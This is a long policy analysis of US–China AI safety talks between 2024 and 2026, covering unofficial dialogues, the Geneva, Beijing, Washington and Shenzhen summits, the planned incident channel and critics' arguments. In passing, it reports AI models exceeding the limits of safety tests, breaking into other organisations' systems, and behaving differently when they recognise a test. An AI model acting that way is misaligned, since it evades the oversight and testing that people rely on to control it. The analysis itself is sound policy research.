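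A drawback of these talks is that conveners have an interest in finding common ground, and an analyst who embarrasses the hosts may not be invited back. Readers also cannot check a private conversation as they can a translated regulation. The talks also carry a security risk. According to *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, participants may accidentally disclose how capable their country's systems are.

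Researchers can also mistake the product of a dialogue for independent evidence of shared concern. Wasil and Durgin quoted eight passages from joint international statements to show that experts in both countries saw similar dangers. Five of the passages came from IDAIS, whose organisers set out to bring together scientists who wanted to reduce extreme risks. The IDAIS statements show that worried scientists in the two countries can agree on a common text, but not that their colleagues at home share their views.

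There is little sign that convening talks has led these analysts to hide unwelcome results. Siddiqui's team found only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, and Singer's concluded that Beijing had supported CnAISDA mainly for international status. Neither finding helps a convener raise money. Their interest in convening may affect which subjects analysts choose more than what they conclude. By October 2026 Sheehan was also publicly advising on the official talks. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to assess models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

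### A joint report in November 2026

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event, published a joint text called *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Its leaders were Qiao Qian of Renmin University in Beijing, Zeng Yi, who leads the city's AI safety institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and several European safety groups, but no leading American AI company. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions, so the British contribution may be smaller than the list of leaders suggests.

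The report divides frontier risks into five areas. It treats crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing because they already cause harm. Effects on jobs, education and thinking build up more slowly. Catastrophic and existential risks, which include loss of control, deception and self-replication, need "forward-looking assessment" because people do not yet understand what could trigger them. Where harm might be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and ensuring that humans can take over or shut the system down.

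Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. They ask countries to produce comparable safety tests, check whether developers keep their promises, respond jointly to incidents, coordinate their oversight of agents and open models, and help poorer countries build expertise.

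The report leaves out military AI, although it acknowledges the subject's importance. Its executive summary does not call for a slowdown, list prohibited abilities, or set a computing-power threshold for frontier AI. The ranking is much closer to CAICT's than to the early IDAIS statements, even though Zeng had signed three of those and Ó hÉigeartaigh the one from Shanghai. Evidently, the same scholars can sign an urgent warning in one setting and a cautious survey in another. Much of the difference probably comes from the World Internet Conference project's wider membership, which includes companies and state bodies. That breadth makes the report better evidence of what Chinese institutions will accept, though it does not represent any government's position.

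### Traces in government positions

The most likely case of these talks influencing a government is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants had already found that they shared this aim, and Kahl said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and credited the progress to the glossary published three months earlier. Neither provided a memo, a draft or the name of an official who had brought the idea into the negotiations.

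The American half of the agreement also has a simpler explanation. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl ran Pentagon policy at the time, so the dialogue may have taken the idea from the government. The talks could still have made the wording more familiar in Beijing, but the public record shows only that similar ideas appeared in an order that suggests influence.

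For IDAIS, the closest match is the call for "early warning thresholds" in CnAISDA's launch document, a term used in the Venice statement five months earlier. How the term got there is fairly clear, because Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng had signed the Venice statement and were also behind CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues present CnAISDA as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems. But the Chinese version of the document omits the thresholds, and an association with no power over companies is still some way from government policy.

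In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described official talks in similar terms. According to Concordia AI, he said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". But American officials had worried for years about terrorists using AI, so the similar wording is only weak evidence of influence. Xi's reference to loss of control that July is even weaker evidence, given the doubts in DigiChina's forum about what he meant.

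Better proof that unofficial talks changed policy may never appear, because such talks allow a government to adopt an idea without admitting where it came from. A dialogue that changed a policy could leave much the same public record as one that did not.

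## Official US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

Governments usually publish what they agree in official talks, so outsiders can check the results more easily than those of private dialogues. Over two and a half years of intermittent contact, the United States and China announced an understanding about nuclear weapons, a dialogue that went by two names, and a plan to warn each other about AI incidents.

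### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Biden administration had pushed hard to discuss it, and Beijing at first showed no interest. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former official in that administration recalled that the Chinese were unhappy with American export controls and felt competition over AI was intensifying. The official said they changed their minds once they realised that the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries and that talking had little downside for them.

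This is one American's view of Chinese motives, but Scott Singer and his colleagues came to a similar conclusion about CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They thought Beijing wanted to be part of the discussion more than it wanted any particular result.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie commentary from May 2026, Singer explained why the Geneva meeting failed. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The meeting therefore provides little evidence about whether Chinese scientists or regulators feared losing control of AI, since the Chinese delegation included few people who could have answered technical questions.

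Better delegations might not have been enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that talks also need agencies that can test models, define thresholds, weigh economic interests against security and authorise the next step. Without them, two leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls past efforts that turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stopped because of unrelated disputes.

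In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this agreement in one sentence, but does not explain the connection. The agreement required no change in US policy because it matched the Pentagon's existing policy.

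The understanding also left most questions about AI in nuclear command systems unsettled. According to Concordia AI's summary of his views, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought a total ban on AI in these systems was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Under the 2024 wording, an AI system could still analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles, and a president who believed a false warning would still formally be in control.

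### Two years without official talks

The former Biden official told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely. According to Concordia AI, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

Some well-connected people in China kept asking for talks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither could make commitments for the government, but they probably would not both have made these requests abroad if Beijing had strongly opposed them.

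### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had discussed AI constructively and would set up a dialogue between the two governments. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this on 19 May and added that the two countries should promote both the development and governance of AI. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

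American accounts of what the leaders had achieved differed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, listed future talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, listed AI and cyber competition among the critical issues that got "only a light touch". Both accounts can be true, because the presidents could have endorsed a dialogue briefly and left the difficult parts to their staff.

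The two governments also seemed to want different agendas. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. His wording was broad enough to cover almost any topic.

Chinese scholars who wrote about the summit mostly asked for modest steps. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called a sweeping framework unrealistic. Xiao preferred technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises in which the two countries work through the same emergency, shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, but warned that China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United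 States alone had defined. Cai also did not want AI security to become an excuse for restricting open models or scientific contacts.

Chip controls remained the main source of tension. Researchers at Fudan University noted that a US House committee was advancing a bill to tighten American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. On the second day of the summit, Anthropic warned in a report that Chinese labs could use loopholes in the controls to come within a few months of American models. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reported that on 1 June the People's Daily welcomed cooperation on AI but attached conditions.

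Singer thought this attempt could succeed where the Geneva talks had failed because Chinese models would soon have capabilities and risks similar to those of the best American models. Criminals could use a Chinese model to cause a catastrophe as easily as an American one. A country that cannot build dangerous models may see foreign warnings about them as an attempt to hold it back, but once it can build them, it also has to worry about its own accidents and criminals.

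Singer was partly making a prediction, and events that summer gave it some support. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot was among the developers whose models acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. They took about four months.

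### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

During the wait, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, set out what he thought the talks could achieve. He thought binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now. In the approach he called "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own reasons, and contact between them helps both do it better.

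In the approach Sheehan describes, each government makes its own AI safer whether or not the other does the same, because an accident would hurt its own people. The most important decisions are therefore domestic, and any binding agreement would be an added benefit.

The two countries then share some of what they know about testing. Sheehan's examples are tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Such exchanges are risky because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it, so he would share only methods that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. If direct technical exchanges seemed too dangerous, officials could instead discuss their general approach to testing.

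The percentages are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, but the principle is still useful for sorting proposals. For example, a method for detecting that a model behaves better when it recognises a test would help both countries and reveal little, whereas a detailed biology test might show a weapons maker which steps are hardest.

Sheehan thought the exchange could go in both directions. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese officials have years of experience with registration, mandatory testing and technical standards. He thought Americans could learn from how China's system works, but he did not want the United States to copy it. Many parts of it conflict with American free speech.

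Contact should also show each country what the other is doing. Officials who know nothing about their rival's precautions will assume there are none and speed up. Sheehan did not expect the two sides to trust each other. Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but by asking detailed questions they can often learn whether anyone has thought hard about it.

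His last condition was that the United States must not trade chips for safety work. He argued that real progress requires people who want to solve the problem, and that a government that promises safety work only to get better chips will do it badly. If Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips, the Americans should, in his view, walk away.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, also opposed offering chips in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls" to change Beijing's calculations. Sheehan's point about half-hearted concessions counts against this plan too, since a government that agrees to safety measures under pressure has little reason to carry them out well. McGuire could reply that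 fewer chips would limit what careless Chinese developers could build, whatever their government wanted.

Sheehan's plan also has weaknesses. He assumes that more information will calm both sides, but American officials might learn that Chinese companies do very little testing for loss of control, which would confirm their fears. Self-interest may also keep both countries racing. Sheehan admitted that his approach might not be enough if AI advanced in certain ways, and said both countries would then have to adapt quickly.

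### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

Over the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with the proposal, which went much further than parallel safety work.

Amodei wrote that setting a global pace would require cooperation with China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on chips. On 14 September, Guo told reporters in Beijing that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook".

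The objection is clearer in another Global Times article, Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). Chen described recent incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and warned that no winner of the race could escape the risks. But Chen questioned motives, citing a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

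This makes the ministry's response weak evidence about what Chinese officials fear. Even a government terrified of losing control of AI would still have reason to reject a plan that kept it permanently in second place. Guo criticised the rhetoric but did not say what China would do if someone proposed a slowdown without tighter chip controls.

Other Chinese voices were friendlier. The day after Guo spoke, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Sheehan and Zhuang's November article found scepticism but no outright rejection, which suggests that the foreign ministry's line was harsher than the views of many people in Chinese technology and policy circles. Those people don't decide policy, though. Nobody has formally offered a slowdown either, and they might be less open to one if somebody did.

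Trump rejected a slowdown too. He repeatedly said that whoever won AI "wins" and that regulation would help China. By the time Xi arrived in Washington, neither government was asking for slower AI development.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Economic officials held the first exchange when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in the days before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during their trade consultations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva. Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

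The presidents' public statements were less alike. On 24 September Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House published its results on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

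| | White House fact sheet | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Communication channel for SI incidents | Communication channel for AI incidents |

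The American name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, used it. The agreement is therefore not evidence that Beijing wanted to discuss superhuman AI.

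Apart from the name, the two texts match closely and contain very little. Neither defines what counts as an incident. A channel would be of limited use if the US expected a warning whenever a model escaped from a test and China expected one only for attacks on power stations.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"), 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The account proposed that they first define what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report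 one. The account also wanted AI governance to include more countries.

This is one of the clearest signs that people near the Chinese government expected to discuss loss of control with Americans. The article mentions models that escape, so it almost certainly means loss of control in the sense that Western researchers use. But the account did not say that the negotiators themselves had chosen these topics.

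China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but the ministry did not seem to be running it. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) ("When Will the First Meeting of the China-US AI Dialogue Take Place? Foreign Ministry Responds").

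That department may well be one that handles trade. Economic officials have regular contact with each other and direct access to their presidents, which the diplomats in Geneva may have lacked. They also negotiate over chips. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, so the people in charge of the AI talks will find it hard to follow Sheehan's advice to keep the two subjects apart.

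### Shenzhen and the meeting due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". This is close to the second step of Sheehan's plan, although Bessent did not mention Sheehan. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

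Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described the meeting as warm but the dispute over chips as unresolved. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi again called for the two countries to address AI risks together, while Trump opposed global AI rules.

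The day after the meeting, Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Either version would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone that picks its own target, while a rule about major actions probably would not. Until both governments publish the same wording, Bessent's remarks are better evidence that the presidents discussed the subject than of what they agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls for the same caution, because the short article reports that the leaders accepted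 "minimum guardrails" without specifying what they are.

The separate dialogue meeting may not have happened on time. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion piece for the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The magazine still described the meeting as due that month. By early December, there was no clear public sign that officials had held or postponed the meeting. They may have met quietly, or the Americans may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they had promised "by November". Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

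### Why the talks resumed

There are three common explanations for the return to official talks: that research had revealed a shared concern, that AI had become much better at hacking, and that the presidents needed something to announce. The main thing to explain is why Washington changed its position. Xi had spoken of cooperation on AI in 2025, and Zhao and Fu asked for talks early in 2026, while the Trump administration had at first dismissed the subject.

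Research on Chinese views does not explain the timing of the talks well. Concordia AI published its first survey in 2023, and Sheehan published his article on China's changing views in August 2024, so most of the evidence was available throughout the two years when the governments were not talking. No American official has publicly said that such a study changed their mind.

The research may have affected what the two sides discussed once they had decided to meet. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended talks on testing models for dangerous abilities and on keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals, and Bessent later named both subjects. But an official could have chosen the same subjects after reading about one serious cyberattack. The research had also made it easier to answer anyone in Washington who said that China did not care about AI safety.

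New cyber capabilities fit the timing of the talks much better. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the presidents agreed on a dialogue in May. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had argued a week before the summit that security concerns about Mythos made it time for such talks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also used Mythos as an example that week when it described AI risk as a global issue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model increased high-level concern in both countries.

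That summer's escapes from safety tests explain the September results even better, since a channel for incidents is an obvious response to a series of them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. AI had received only light attention in May, which makes it unlikely that Mythos alone had frightened the two presidents into talking.

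Summit politics could explain the AI talks. Trump and Xi planned up to four meetings in 2026 and needed results from each. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that in Beijing they also adopted a new description of their relationship, "constructive strategic stability". A dialogue on AI suited that slogan and required almost nothing of either side. The same reasoning seems to have worked in 2024, when, by the former Biden official's account, Beijing saw little downside in talking. If summits were the main cause, the talks should weaken when the presidents stop meeting, and a missed deadline in November would be an early sign.

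According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The presidents had agreed on the dialogue two months earlier, so the partnerships cannot have been the original reason.

Some former American officials value the talks as a way to learn about Chinese AI, whether or not the two countries share any concerns. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that talking to the Chinese is "how we get visibility" into their AI. Chow quotes Chu as asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

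Chu left that post long ago and was not explaining the Trump administration's decision. But many people in Washington who distrust Beijing could accept her argument, which may help the dialogue survive politically. The argument would also make the dialogue less useful for safety, because a Chinese engineer who suspects that the Americans are looking for weaknesses will not describe which tests a model failed. The other country would need those results most.

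The available evidence suggests that the summits gave the two governments an occasion to talk about AI, and that hacking by AI systems gave the Americans a reason to do so. The research probably had less influence on the decision to talk than either of these, though it gave officials on both sides some specific topics to discuss.

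## How security-minded critics judged the evidence and the people presenting it

Few security-minded critics in Washington deny that some Chinese scientists and officials worry about AI. Critics object instead that the worried people lack power, that talking to Beijing would harm US interests, or that the Chinese scientists who address American audiences serve the Chinese government. These objections need separate answers, because a scientist can be sincere but powerless, and the United States can still give away secrets in talks with a government that is afraid of AI.

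### Party control and the speed of adoption

Channing Lee made the strongest case that the people worried about AI lack power, in an essay published days after Xi Jinping left Washington in September 2026. Lee directs global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help the United States compete with China in technology.

Lee agrees that China is debating AI but thinks Americans misread the debate. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast companies should build stronger models when nobody is sure how to test or secure them. In Lee's account, the Chinese argue about control and speed. Control mostly means the Communist Party's command over information, data and public order, and speed has much to do with how quickly the economy adopts AI.

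Lee's main evidence is a September essay on six kinds of AI risk by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which appeared in a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. Chen began with hostile forces that use fake video, fake audio and automated accounts to deepen social divisions. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter rules on data, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but did not ask for slower development.

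Lee then sorts Chinese institutions by what they care about most.

| Main concern | Institutions | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ministry of State Security, Cyberspace Administration | Domestic political security, content rules, registration, security assessments |
| Speed | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry | The "AI Plus" plan, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
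| Frontier risk | Science ministry, Shanghai AI Lab, some academics | Ethics review, "yellow lines" and "red lines", international statements |

Lee admits that the categories overlap. The industry ministry helped issue the rules for labelling AI content, and the Cyberspace Administration supervises TC260, whose latest framework covers loss of control. Even so, Lee thinks the frontier-risk group has far less authority than the other two. Lee also thinks Chinese developers worry more about a politically sensitive answer that could endanger their business than about a catastrophe years away. On military AI, which Concordia AI's surveys leave out, Lee finds little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone there wants restraint.

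Analysts who favour talks had already conceded much of this. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Beijing's safety concerns had risen but remained tied to geopolitical competition. Singer and colleagues thought the government had backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and the China Media Project had warned against mistaking shared words for shared aims. Sheehan's later plan for parallel safety work relies on Chinese officials wanting to avoid accidents in China, and doesn't require loss of control to be Beijing's greatest fear.

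Officials in Lee's "speed" camp may become interested in safety for practical reasons, without ever joining the frontier-risk community. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia AI's latest survey as evidence that official concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. This shift began as companies put agents to work. The Chinese government wants agents almost everywhere by 2030, which would create many more places where one can go wrong.

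Evidence from Chinese companies supports Lee more strongly. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's chief executive had signed the IDAIS statement of March 2024, which said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A self-training model that Zhipu's staff had approved might not violate the statement, but it would come close. This shows that a chief executive's signature may do little to restrain the company. It doesn't show that Chinese companies are unusually reckless, since American companies also want AI to help build its successors.

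Lee is probably right about who holds power, but how much this matters depends on what the talks are for. Ministries that are now pursuing political security or rapid adoption would have to enforce any agreement to hold back the most capable systems, and there is little evidence that they would. An exchange about hackers or faulty agents needs much less, because the Cyberspace Administration has its own reasons to control both.

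Lee asks "whose control?" about Xi's phrase "human control," and the question is also useful for diplomats. An American who signs a statement containing that phrase may mean only that people can switch a system off, but Chinese officials could cite the same statement to justify Party supervision of everything a model tells its users.

### The argument from China's record on disasters

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley had taken a darker view three years earlier. Both then worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which has received over $13 million from the funder that supported Sheehan's project. Their Foreign Affairs article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), argued that the danger of AI accidents was most severe in China. It opens with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and its operators' mistakes caused the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War while the superpowers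 were watching each other's missiles, and an authoritarian government made it worse.

In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster about a survey in which about four in five Chinese respondents were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. She thought the danger came from what lay behind this optimism, not from optimism itself. She pointed to a loose safety culture, a drive to go where Americans would hesitate, and a state that suppresses the memory of disasters so that the public never learns from them.

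Her examples came from public health, where the authorities had harassed, detained or discredited people who warned about HIV in blood transfusions in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and Covid in Wuhan. Drexel added the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos.

This argument doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders say about AI, because officials who punish the first person to report a fault lose the chance to fix it while it is small. Drexel and Kelley also doubted that China's AI safety voices had much influence. Drexel thought Chinese writing on AI safety from before ChatGPT looked "somewhat peripheral", and Kelley asked whether Beijing's support for international standards was "all for show". They said this in 2023, before the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety and Xi's reference to loss of control.

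The incidents of 2026 neither confirm nor refute Drexel and Kelley's theory. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that year, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot exceeded the limits of a safety test. A simple count of known accidents would make the United States look at least as careless as China. But Drexel and Kelley expect Chinese accidents to stay hidden, so a low Chinese count would also fit their theory.

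Disclosure is not guaranteed in the United States either. Thorbecke reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models attacked, has wondered what would have happened if his company had kept quiet. She also cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. That leaves outsiders with little evidence, though a lack of published results does not prove that accidents happened.

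In 2023, Drexel and Kelley advised setting international norms, monitoring dangerous work in Chinese labs and restricting China's access to advanced chips. Drexel developed the argument in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), where he called China's safety culture probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk that either country could influence. He concluded that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own might do more good than limited safety agreements. He rated the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", which was still the highest of the four areas he examined. He also wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible, because he expected near-equal rivals to lower their standards as they raced each other.

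By June 2026 Drexel had moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he dismissed meetings of scientists and joint red-teaming as "idealistic". But he argued that the two rivals might build shared controls out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with nuclear weapons, and that Washington should try to shape those controls first. He now thought neither country was likely to gain a decisive and lasting lead, since Chinese labs trailed American ones by only months.

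Drexel wrote in 2025 that near-equality is dangerous and in 2026 that it is likely to last. If both are true, the United States has to manage it, and agreements become more valuable. Drexel accepts this only in part, because he considers autonomous weapons, gene editing and AI in high-risk industries promising areas for agreement but does not include loss of control.

The accident argument can support talks as easily as oppose them. If a cross-border AI disaster is most likely to start in China, Americans gain a great deal from better testing by Chinese developers and even more from early warning of an accident. Five months after Chernobyl, governments including the Soviet Union's adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries.

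A government that hides accidents from its own citizens may also hide them from a rival, so an alert channel could go unused when it matters most. Drexel's call for monitoring is a sensible response. The accident argument therefore supports backing a channel with independent ways of finding out what happened, rather than having no channel.

### What talks might cost

Some of the clearest warnings about leaked know-how come from supporters of talks, including Sheehan and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Sheehan's rule is to share only methods that add much more safety than capability. It helps experts decide what to share deliberately, but it cannot prevent careless remarks in informal conversation.

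The fear that Beijing will demand chips in return has a precedent in climate negotiations. Webster, the interviewer, pointed out in 2023 that Washington had wanted to keep those negotiations separate from disputes such as Taiwan, but Beijing had insisted on linking them. He asked whether the same would happen with AI. Drexel answered that it was too early to tell because neither government had decided how much AI risk mattered to it.

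By 2026, even people who disagreed about how hard to press Beijing on chips, such as Sheehan and Chris McGuire, opposed Washington trading chip access for promises about shared risks. Thorbecke, who favours dialogue, also opposed it.

Jake Sullivan (2026) argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest dangers. He was Biden's national security adviser when the United States imposed its broad chip controls and when it held the Geneva talks, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the controls and the talks.

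So far the trade has not happened in public. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the presidents still discussed AI. This is one case, and the pressure could grow if the talks produce something an American president wants to keep.

American politicians warn most often about restraint by the United States alone. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could hand the lead to China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Two Democratic senators made a similar argument against a bill to halt construction of AI data centres. Mark Warner called it "idiocy" that would help China, and John Fetterman called it "China First".

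How long the American lead would last if the United States alone held back depends heavily on whether it slowed down or stopped. If Sacks's estimate is right, a complete halt would use up the lead in six to nine months. Slowing progress by a fifth would instead use up about 2.4 months of the lead each year, so it would last between two and a half and nearly four years.

Both figures assume that Chinese companies would keep up their pace without American companies to follow. Drexel describes them as "fast followers", so they might slow down too, which would make the American lead last longer. The objection is strong against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a few weeks of extra testing.

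Sacks, Warner and Fetterman were also talking about American rules, and official talks with China have not included requests for any. Their point applies to the talks only indirectly, if evidence of Chinese caution persuades Americans to slow down and turns out to be wrong. That risk is a good reason to demand better evidence, particularly test results that outsiders can check.

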